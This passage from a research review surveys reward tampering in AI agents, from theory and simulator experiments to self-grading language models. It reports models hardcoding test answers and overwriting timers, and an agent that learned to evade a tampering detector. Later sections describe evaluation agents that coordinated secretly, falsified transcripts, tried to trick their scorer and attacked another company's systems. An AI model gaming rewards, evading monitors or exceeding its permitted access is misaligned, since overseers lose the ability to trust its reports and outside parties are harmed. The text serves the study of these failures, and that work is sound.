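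A world with two states shows why this helps. Suppose at most one state is corrupt, and an ordinary agent observes a reward of 0 in the first and 1 in the second. It can rule out only one possibility, that the true rewards are 1 and 0, because both observations would then be false. Now suppose the agent can observe both states' rewards from either state, and sees 0 and 1 each time. These observations could be wrong only if both states were corrupt, so the agent knows the true rewards are 0 and 1.

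Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of this. If at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn all the true rewards as long as it can observe the reward for each state from at least one of the following:

- a state that it knows is safe
- more than 2q different states

The second condition works by majority vote. If three states may be corrupt, seven observations of the same reward include at least four correct ones. Once the agent has learned the true rewards, it can pursue them, and its average regret per step falls to zero over time.

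The proof also assumes that the agent can always get from any state to any other. It guarantees only that learning takes a finite time. With ten states, four actions and an average of up to five steps to get from one state to another, its upper bound on that time is about 21 billion steps. The bound is so large because the agent in the proof wanders at random until it has seen everything, so an agent that explores more efficiently could learn much faster.

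The limit on corrupt states is the more important assumption. It fails when one change corrupts every state, as when one photograph is held in front of ten cameras. If the robot tapes a picture to its lens, the picture goes wherever the robot goes, so a majority vote among readings from different rooms does not help.

The 2017 paper uses these conditions to compare several ways of teaching an agent what people want. Ordinary reinforcement learning meets them only if there is no corruption. An agent that learns by watching a person act does somewhat better, but it mostly learns about states it could soon reach, so it may not have enough independent observations. Stories can describe almost any state, and an agent can hear them in many places. A person can also evaluate the agent's past behaviour after the agent has returned to a lab where its sensors are secure.

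Everitt and colleagues think that stories and evaluations could solve the problem of faulty sensors under fairly realistic assumptions. But people's evaluations may be biased, and an agent that learns from stories might find a place where it hears only stories about its own greatness.

If an agent can't get this kind of feedback, it can reduce the risk by choosing at random among the states with high observed rewards instead of always choosing the highest. Under the assumptions that made the task easy, this limits the average regret to about 0.06 per step when at most 0.1% of states are corrupt. The method relies on false rewards being rare, so it would not help much if the robot could put up its photograph in every room.

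### Putting the reward inside the world

Standard simulators give an agent its reward through a channel it cannot touch, so researchers cannot use them to study tampering. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulator without this protection. All feedback passes through objects in a three-dimensional world, typically a pair of blocks whose distance apart represents a number. The agent controls a figure that can push or throw the blocks. Moving one block makes only the next reading false, while moving the other makes every later reading false.

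The simulator separately records how well the agent is really doing. Programs that supply the feedback can use these records, but the agent sees only the number that the blocks represent. Kumar and colleagues intended this as a simple test that an agent design should pass before anyone uses it where tampering is possible.

The blocks can stand for a person. In one example, a personal assistant regularly asks its user for ratings. It might get the user addicted to games, because a user with predictable tastes is easier to please. Its ratings would go up, although the user would not have wanted this at the start. Pushing a block is much simpler than influencing a person, so success in the simulator does not show that a design would be safe with people.

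### Rating an action that the agent did not take

Uesato and colleagues used this simulator to test decoupled feedback. Their agents learn from approval, a supervisor's rating of an action. The rating already accounts for the action's long-term consequences, so the agent only has to choose the action with the highest expected rating at each step, without planning ahead.

An agent of this kind can still tamper if an action raises its own rating. To prevent this, the agent could describe each action to a supervisor and wait for a rating before taking it, so that the action couldn't affect its rating, but this would be slow. Uesato and colleagues get a similar effect without the wait. At each step, the agent chooses two actions independently, using the same probabilities. It takes one, asks the supervisor to rate the other, and learns only from that rating.

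Suppose the agent can either clean, which has a true rating of 1, or push a block, which has a true rating of 0 but adds 10 to whatever rating the agent receives at that step. It currently chooses each action half the time. The first row of the table shows what the agent would learn if the supervisor rated the action it took. In the other rows, the supervisor rates an independently chosen action.

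| Feedback | Average rating for cleaning | Average rating for pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the action taken | 1 | 10 |
| Decoupled: pushing adds 10 to every rating | 6 | 5 |
| Decoupled: pushing fixes every rating at 10 | 5.5 | 5 |
| Decoupled: pushing adds 10 only to ratings of pushing | 1 | 5 |

In the second row, pushing a block raises the average for both actions by 5, so cleaning keeps its lead of 1. Uesato and colleagues prove this for any corruption that adds the same amount whichever action the agent asks about. For a policy π that gives action k a probability π(k) and receives feedback d, the learning rule changes the policy's settings in proportion to d · ∇ log π(k). If c is the amount that tampering adds, its average effect on the update is

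E[c] · E[∇ log π(k)] = 0.

The two averages can be calculated separately because the agent chooses the actions independently. The second is zero because the probabilities of all the actions always add up to 1. On average, the agent therefore learns as if nobody had tampered with the ratings.

The theorem does not cover the other two rows. When pushing fixes every rating at 10, the false ratings carry no information, but the agent can still learn from the steps when it did not push. If the false ratings became permanent, it would learn nothing more. In the last row, decoupling fails and the agent learns to push. This could happen if the assistant had persuaded a person to approve of manipulation. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption excludes many realistic kinds of corruption.

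### The 2020 experiments

In the main test, an agent had to collect apples. Small apples were worth 1 each, and a large apple worth 10 lay behind a door that opened when the agent stood on a sensor. Taking the large apple ended the episode, so the best plan was to collect the small ones first. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10.

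The experiments used two learning methods, Q-learning and policy gradients, with ordinary and decoupled approval. A comparison agent was trained on the true reward through a secure channel. All the other agents in the table received their feedback through the blocks.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
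| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure reward channel | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with the secure channel gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% rate is a rough estimate of how often an agent disturbs them without any incentive. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched this rate and collected nearly as much true reward. The Q-learning version had a somewhat higher rate, even with a correction for asking about some actions more often than others. Without the correction, it tampered in 19% of episodes.

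Much of the improvement came from approval alone. The ordinary approval agents did not seek out the blocks, because they optimized only the rating at the next step. They tampered when they came across a block while collecting apples. Decoupling removed much of this remaining tampering. Uesato and colleagues warn that the benefit of short-sightedness will probably vary from task to task.

The supervisor was also unusually good, because its ratings came from a network that had already learned the task from the true reward. These ratings did not penalise tampering, which makes the result more impressive, but they did reflect the long-term value of every action. A person supervising an unfamiliar task could not rate actions so well. Each agent's results come from only two training runs, though these mostly agreed.

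Designers who rely on catching the agent risk training it to evade detection, as happened with the tampering detector. The detector was a neural network trained on examples of tampering and honest behaviour. When tested on a standard agent it had not seen before, it caught every episode with tampering. The researchers then trained a new agent with a penalty for behaviour that looked like tampering, and ended the episode whenever the detector was more than 50% sure. The agent learned to turn back and forth between the two blocks and move each a little at a time. In 46% of episodes, it tampered without the detector ending the episode.

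Decoupled approval doesn't depend on recognising tampering, so an agent cannot defeat it by making its tampering hard to recognise. The next section covers Africa and Ting's 2025 experiment, which tests a form of decoupling on language models that grade their own work.

### Telling real results from false ones

A tampering detector could still be useful when designers cannot decouple the feedback. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a language model's internal representations could reveal tampering with several measurements at once. The paper introduced four sets of examples, each with a real outcome and several measurements of it.

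Each set contains trusted examples, which are simple enough for people to be sure the measurements are right, and untrusted examples. A detector may learn from the measurements in both groups, but it doesn't get the real outcomes of the untrusted examples. It must separate real successes from false ones when all the measurements indicate success.

The first set models the vault with short computer programs that each put a diamond inside, then let a protector and a robber act on it. Three measurements check how shiny and how hard the contents are, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints them. In one example, the robber takes the diamond and leaves a rock that is just as hard, while the protector has changed the program so that the other two checks always succeed. The training data contain 5,000 trusted examples and 20,000 untrusted ones, and 10% of the untrusted ones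 are false successes.

| Examples | What the measurements check | How well detection worked |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Shine, hardness and printed name | Four methods clearly beat the simple ones |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | Bank website, call to the bank and transactions | The best method beat the simple ones but was far from perfect |
| Edited texts | Signs that an editing rule applied | The best method beat the simple ones but fell short of a detector trained on the real outcomes |
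| Computer functions | Whether the function passes its tests | No method beat the simplest ones |

Roger and colleagues score a detector by how often it ranks a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. For the diamond examples, they write in their results section that no method came close to a detector trained on the real outcomes, but in their summary they write that four did. On the stories, some simple methods scored well below 0.5, so they tended to rank false successes above real ones.

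One of the better methods learns to detect tampering from failed attempts, which leave measurements that disagree. For example, a thief might change the printed name but forget about the hardness. Researchers first train a language model to predict the measurements. They then train a small classifier on the model's internal representations to separate examples with conflicting measurements from trusted examples. If successful tampering looks similar inside the model to a failed attempt, the classifier should recognise it even when every measurement agrees. The method requires several measurements because it relies on conflicts between them.

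The method is less suited to the edited texts and the computer functions, which contain no strong evidence of failed tampering. The functions were also difficult because their individual measurements were harder to predict. The same kind of score for these predictions was 0.97 in the diamond examples but only 0.77 for the functions. A model that cannot predict the measurements well may not represent the real outcome clearly enough for a detector to find it.

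The office robot would also leave evidence if it taped up its photograph crookedly before getting it right. The owner could use those failed attempts to train a detector. But the examples from 2023 were fixed, and no agent was trying to avoid detection. If the owner penalised the robot whenever the detector flagged it, the robot would have a reason to find a method that the detector missed, as the agent with the two blocks did.

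## What trained systems do

Most of the agents in the earlier sections choose whichever action has the highest expected value under their reward or utility function. Developers train language models and most game-playing networks by adjusting the numbers inside a network so that its behaviour earns more reward. Researchers disagree about whether the resulting network pursues reward as a goal. If it doesn't, it might have no motive to tamper in situations where AIXI would.

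### Does training make an agent want reward?

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that training usually doesn't produce reward optimisers. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without reward. A reward-optimising cleaning robot would choose a dirty floor and full reward over a clean floor and no reward. The definition is about choices, so an agent could satisfy it without representing reward anywhere in its network.

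The argument covers policy-gradient methods, which developers also use on language models. In the simplest of them, REINFORCE, the system takes an action a, receives a reward r, and changes its settings θ by

Δθ = α · (r − b) · ∇ log π(a).

Here π(a) is the probability the system gave to the action, b is a running average of past rewards, and α sets the size of the change. Actions that earn more than the average become more likely, and those that earn less become less likely. The reward only scales the change. The system does not need to predict the reward or have any information about it.

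In Turner's example, somebody presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The parts of the network that recognise rubbish and move the arm were active when the robot decided to do this, so the reward strengthens them. No thought about the button led to the decision, so training does not strengthen an interest in it. If the robot later works out what the button does, it has no established motive to press it.

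The robot may even have a motive to leave the button alone. Pressing it would train the robot to press it again, which would leave it less time to put away rubbish. The realistic agent described earlier keeps its utility function for a similar reason. Turner thinks this reasoning also explains why most people don't wirehead. They have come to care about things such as their dogs, and would not want to stop caring about them.

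Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, adds that the robot might still take control of the button to stop people from changing its values. An onlooker could easily mistake this for wireheading, even though the robot would have no need to press the button.

Turner argues that selecting for high reward does not have to produce reward optimisers, just as evolution selected for passing on genes without producing people whose main aim is to pass on their genes. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever goes along with reward. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

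Turner's argument is more reassuring about agents that overwrite their reward than about agents that stage false scenes. The cleaning robot's reward function uses camera images, so its reward correlates more closely with clean pictures than with clean floors. A robot that had learned to want clean pictures might never touch its reward counter, but it would still put a photograph of a clean floor in front of its lens.

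### What happens when an agent stumbles on a shortcut

Training can teach an agent to tamper even if the agent doesn't want reward. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 0.8 for sweeping and 1 for using the photograph. If it has a one-in-a-million chance of trying the photograph in each training episode, there is about a 1% chance that it will do so at least once in 10,000 episodes. At one in ten thousand per episode, that chance rises to about 63%.

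Once the robot has tried the photograph, r − b is about 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so the update makes the robot more likely to use it again. If the robot has only these two options and uses the photograph with probability p, the average update towards the photograph is proportional to p(1 − p). This is about 250 times larger when the robot uses the photograph in half of episodes than when it does so in one in a thousand. The behaviour can therefore stay rare for a long time and then quickly become common.

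Turner considers the objection that an AI might hit its reward button while exploring, and accepts that training would then make it press the button more. He proposes keeping the button away from the AI until it can foresee what pressing it would do. This is sensible for a button that the designers know about, but it helps less with a shortcut they have overlooked, such as a poster that a robot could knock in front of its own lens.

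He also points out that the theorems guaranteeing that a learner finds the best policy assume that it explores thoroughly. If these theorems applied to people, everyone would eventually seek out a sufficiently rewarding drug, even one on the other side of the world. An AI that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so he expects real systems to explore far less. Cohen, Catt and Hutter's theorem about agents that keep trying everything supports his claim that such exploration is dangerous.

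A language model is trained on text about rewards, graders and cheating before its reinforcement learning begins, so it can come up with a shortcut without first finding it through random exploration. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet analysed this case. By 2025 he accepted that thoughts about reward could be present early enough for training to strengthen them, and he considered direct reward optimisation more likely than he had before.

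He still predicts that standard training alone will not produce a system that interferes with its reward signal and chooses reward over the task more than 70% of the time in a variety of settings. The prediction excludes systems instructed to maximise reward or trained on examples of doing so.

Training on many kinds of task might also encourage an interest in reward. The original essay acknowledges that if an agent has to solve mazes and write sonnets, only the mazes reinforce its maze-solving skill, while both tasks could reinforce thinking about reward. It adds that other motives could produce the same rewarded behaviour. An interest in reward seems a more serious possibility for language models, which developers train on a wide range of tasks, than for a robot that only puts away rubbish.

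The argument is weaker for systems that plan. Turner grants that AIXI would wirehead, but thinks this has no practical relevance because AIXI maximises reward by construction. Critics point to DreamerV3, which learns a model of its world and improves its behaviour using the rewards the model predicts. Neither example settles the matter, because a system could learn to pursue reward or something else whether or not it is trained with a model.

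### Early tests in small worlds

*AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small environments that Leike and colleagues published in 2017, includes an early test. An agent waters tomato plants and earns reward for every plant that looks watered to it. While it stands on a square with a bucket, every plant looks watered. The trained agents learned to use the bucket while the real plants dried out. Using it changed their measurement of the plants but not the plants themselves or the reward rule. Because the agents learned this through training, the test is more relevant to the present dispute than deductions about optimal agents.

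In 2019, Majha and colleagues ran four experiments, one for each of four points in the chain from the world to the reward. They used the planning agent from *AIXIjs* and grids between 7 and 20 squares wide. The agent knew the layout except for the position of a reward dispenser. It lost points for moving and many more for bumping into walls.

The first experiment was the original *AIXIjs* demonstration, in which a special square inflates every later reward. Majha and colleagues added three versions. In one, the square rewrote the reward function so that every state earned the maximum. In another, it replaced the agent's observations so that the agent seemed to be surrounded by gold, the most rewarding sight in that world. In the third, it changed the process that produces observations so that every square appeared to contain gold.

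The agent wireheaded in all four versions. With limited computing power, it did not always notice the opportunity, but it wireheaded consistently when it could plan far enough ahead. The researchers do not report success rates and did not test tampering with the agent's beliefs.

In every version, the agent changed the measurement. The experiments confirm that a planner will tamper at whichever point affects its reward, but they provide little evidence for or against Turner's claim. The planner searched for high reward because its programmers wrote it to, and Turner says most trained systems don't search for high reward.

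### Language models that grade their own work

Developers increasingly ask language models to judge their own answers, and some use the judgements in training. Africa and Ting tested what happens when a model's grade for its own answer becomes its reward.

They begin with a short proof. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the agent always has a tampering action that earns 1, while honest actions earn at most r_task on average, which is less than 1. With a discount factor γ, tampering now and at every later step is worth

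1 + γ/(1 − γ).

An honest action now, followed by the best possible behaviour, is worth at most

r_task + γ/(1 − γ).

Tampering is therefore better by at least 1 − r_task. If honest work earns 0.2, the difference is at least 0.8. The discount factor drops out because the agent can still tamper later whatever it does now, so being honest once doesn't reduce the reward it can get later. The proof identifies the best policy but doesn't show that training will find it.

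For a language model, each action consists of an answer and a grade between 0 and 1. If the reward equals the grade, the model can earn the maximum reward by giving a grade of 1, even when the answer is nonsense. Africa and Ting trained models under three conditions to separate the effect of this incentive from the effect of asking for a grade.

| Condition | Does the model grade its answer? | What determines the reward |
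|---|---|---|
| Control | No | The external score |
| Honest | Yes | The external score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The experiments used two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The three tasks were deciding whether a film review was positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. An automatic measure called ROUGE scored each summary by how much wording it shared with a reference summary.

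Each training run used REINFORCE for 500 rounds, cycling through 100 examples, and changed only small sets of parameters added to the network (a technique called LoRA). In the two conditions with grading, the model wrote its answer first and its grade second, and the reward affected the probabilities of both. Both conditions used the same prompts, so the only difference was whether the grade controlled the reward.

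The result was clearest for Llama's summaries. In the control condition, the model's reward and score both settled at about 0.20. In the Selfgrade condition, its reward rose to between 0.95 and 1.0, near the maximum, while its score stayed near 0.05.

Africa and Ting measure grade inflation as the average grade minus the average external score. In the Selfgrade condition, it was about 0.92 for summaries and about 0.20 for film reviews. In the Honest condition, it was about 0.55 for summaries and close to zero or negative for film reviews and arithmetic.

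### What decoupling changed

The Honest condition is a form of decoupled feedback, because the model's grade cannot affect its reward. Decoupling reduced the inflation in the summaries from 0.92 to 0.55, so more than half of it remained.

Tying the grade to the reward may have raised the grades by less than these figures suggest, because the measure of inflation adds the rise in grades to the fall in scores. If the models in the Honest condition scored about 0.20 for their summaries, as Llama did in the control condition, their average grade was about 0.75. If the inflation of 0.92 corresponds to Llama's score of 0.05, the average grade in the Selfgrade condition was about 0.97. On these assumptions, the grades rose by about 0.22 and the scores fell by 0.15.

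Overconfidence could survive because the reward in the Honest condition does not depend on the grade. As with decoupled approval, the reward's direct effect on grading therefore averages out to zero, so training neither directly encourages high grades nor corrects them. The grades may still drift, since the same network writes the summaries. To make the grades accurate, designers would have to reward the model for matching the external score, which they can do only where they have one.

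Africa and Ting suggest that inflation was worse for summaries because the task is ambiguous, which makes a guaranteed reward more attractive early in training. That is plausible, but their measure also leaves more room for inflation on hard tasks. A grade cannot exceed 1, so a model that scores 0.8 can inflate its grades by at most 0.2, while one that scores 0.05 can inflate them by up to 0.95. A good summary may also get a low ROUGE score because it uses different words from the reference, so a model that gives a decent summary 0.75 might be judging its quality on another scale rather than exaggerating its ROUGE score.

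Mistral kept a score of 0.75 on arithmetic in the Selfgrade condition while inflating the grades it gave itself. Africa and Ting take this as a sign that capable models may treat honest work and tampering as two sources of reward that add up. But correct answers increased reward in this condition only if they led the model to grade itself higher, so Mistral may simply have kept a skill it had before training.

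Llama's poor summaries can also be explained without assuming that it intended to neglect the task. Each update made the model more likely to produce whatever summary came with a high grade, whether or not the summary was good. Once nearly every grade was 1, the reward r nearly equalled its running average b, so r − b was close to zero and the model had almost no signal for improving its summaries.

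The models in the Selfgrade condition changed the measurement, but the researchers had given them control of it. Every round required a grade, so the models could easily try high ones without having to discover a hidden opportunity. The study is therefore good evidence that training reinforces tampering when tampering is easy. It does not show that either model had adopted reward as a goal, because the update rule would have reinforced high grades whether or not they had. Testing for such a goal would require giving the trained models a choice between reward and the task.

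The study also covers only two small models and one simple way to tamper. A more capable model might resist the incentive, or respond to it less obviously. Africa and Ting warn that decoupling may not be enough for a model that understands how people use its grades. Such a model might inflate its grades to win trust or influence whether a company deploys it, even if the grades never affect its reward. Their experiment would not detect this motive.

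### Altered tests and timers

By 2025, larger models had already drawn attention for how they passed programming tests. Some wrote the expected answers into a program instead of writing a function to compute them. Turner found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, cut corners quite often when he used it for coding. A model that copies in the answers exploits a flawed measurement. The tests run as written, but they check too few cases to distinguish a working function from a list of answers.

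In another case, a model that had to make a function run faster overwrote the timer to report zero seconds. This was input tampering, because the timer is a sensor. Some models have also tampered with test code, which likewise changes the measurement.

Turner thinks that most cheating of this kind is consistent with his essay, because the models look for unintended ways to complete a task and do not pursue the reward signal for its own sake. Others take an intermediate view, that OpenAI's o3 wants to have solved the task, but in a sense of "solved" closer to what the tests check than to what people meant. Such a model might alter a test without caring about the reward that training computes from it. The distinction makes little practical difference to someone who relies on the test.

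Anthropic's researchers looked for the more direct behaviour by nudging Claude, step by step, towards editing its own reward function. Claude did so in far fewer than 1% of about 33,000 trials. Those edits changed the measurement in the strictest sense. Turner counts the low rate as support for his view. It does suggest that a model can rarely edit its reward function even when it has the opportunity, but a rare behaviour could still become more common if further training rewarded it, as the calculation with the photograph showed.

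A model's written reasoning doesn't settle what motivates it. A model that writes that it should do something "to get higher reward" may value reward for its own sake or only as a means to something else. It may also be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or imitating what it has read about how AIs think.

### Agents that investigated their scorer

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes what the agents were trying to achieve. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of their work.

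The ExploitGym evaluation gives an agent software with a known weakness. The agent has to use that weakness to retrieve hidden data, called a flag, and an automated scorer checks the result. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, built on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a highly persistent internal model. Some tasks turned out to be impossible because the weakness could not be used in the way the task required. In terms of Africa and Ting's proof, r_task was zero for the agents given these tasks, so they had the most to gain from another way to pass.

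The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. They worked out how to produce the correct flag for any of their tasks without solving it. This took them less than four hours, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt's (2026) short summary of the findings.

At this point, the agents could have exploited a flawed measurement. According to METR, the scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the flags would have passed. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer also checked their transcripts and rejected any flag not obtained in the intended way. They warned newcomers not to look at the flag for their own task, in case it appeared in their transcripts and disqualified them. Hundreds of agents then spent days trying to get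 around the supposed check.

Their main projects correspond closely to the places where the cleaning robot could interfere.

| What the agents worked on | Similar step for the cleaning robot | What they had achieved by 13 July | Type of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing the software under test with an easier version | Putting a photograph in front of the lens | They built easier versions, but METR never saw one take the place of the original | Tried to change the measurement |
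| Altering the transcripts of their own actions | Rewiring the camera | They falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, all on a small scale | Changed a record that they thought the scorer used |
| Understanding and tricking the scorer | Studying the reward function in order to get around it | They gathered information about the scorer but found no general way past it | Sought information, and tried to change the measurement |

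The falsified parts of transcripts that METR found were mostly obvious tests of whether the method worked. The agents found no way to remove earlier actions from the official transcripts. Some deleted local copies anyway, although others had correctly concluded that a scorer would not rely on those copies. None of these changes could have raised a score, because OpenAI's scorer did not read transcripts. But they made the investigation harder, because METR used the transcripts to find out what the agents had done.

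### Breaking in to learn how the scoring worked

The agents attacked Hugging Face in the hope that other runs of the evaluation, stored there, would show how the scoring worked. METR thinks this mattered more to them than finding answer keys, because many of them were already confident that their tasks had no solution. The attack itself was therefore an attempt to learn about the measurement and did not change it.

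The most harmful thing METR describes the agents doing was attacking another company's computers to find out how their scorer worked. About 700 agents took part. Of the 533 that had used the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. This suggests that an agent can be dangerous even if it only wants to learn how its scorer works and doesn't edit it.

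The incident shows that capable models can reason at length about how people score them and act on their conclusions. It is less clear whether they wanted reward, because this was an evaluation and a passing score may not have led to any reward in training. A habit of pursuing scores, learned during earlier training, could explain the behaviour equally well. METR did not investigate how training produced the behaviour.

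Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that might help the others. The agents that organised these experiments often recruited ones that had little of their budget left, and told at least one that its score was already lost. Such agents gave up little by volunteering, so their choice is weaker evidence that they cared about more than their own scores. METR found that the agents joined the attack partly because they were inclined to help their peers, although they recognised that it was unethical and outside their assignment.

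At least 20% of the agents in METR's data showed a clear interest in altering their transcripts. An earlier estimate of around 50% used looser criteria and counted some other attempts to trick the scorer. In every case METR saw, the agents' stated reason was to fool the automated scorer, not to hide from people.

The agents showed no similar interest in disguising their reasoning, even though a scorer with access to the whole transcript would have seen them planning to cheat. METR is not sure why. OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on the content of their reasoning, so the agents may have learned to act as if scorers would not read it. If that is right, the reasoning stayed informative partly because the agents did not expect it to affect their scores, much as a hidden sensor can stay accurate because nobody has tried to feed it false input. The reasoning would probably become less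 reliable if developers began to penalise what they found in it.

The percentages describe one unusual incident, so they are a poor guide to how often such models tamper in ordinary use. METR did not examine whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern. It took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis and let the company remove non-public information from the report. METR states that, except where noted, the removed information was not important to its conclusions.

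The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable. They searched for falsified transcripts using GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. It identified 96 but missed several that the investigators found separately, including one from the agent that had started the message board. METR expects the true number to be somewhat higher and cannot rule out more skilful falsification that neither the investigators nor the AI agents noticed.
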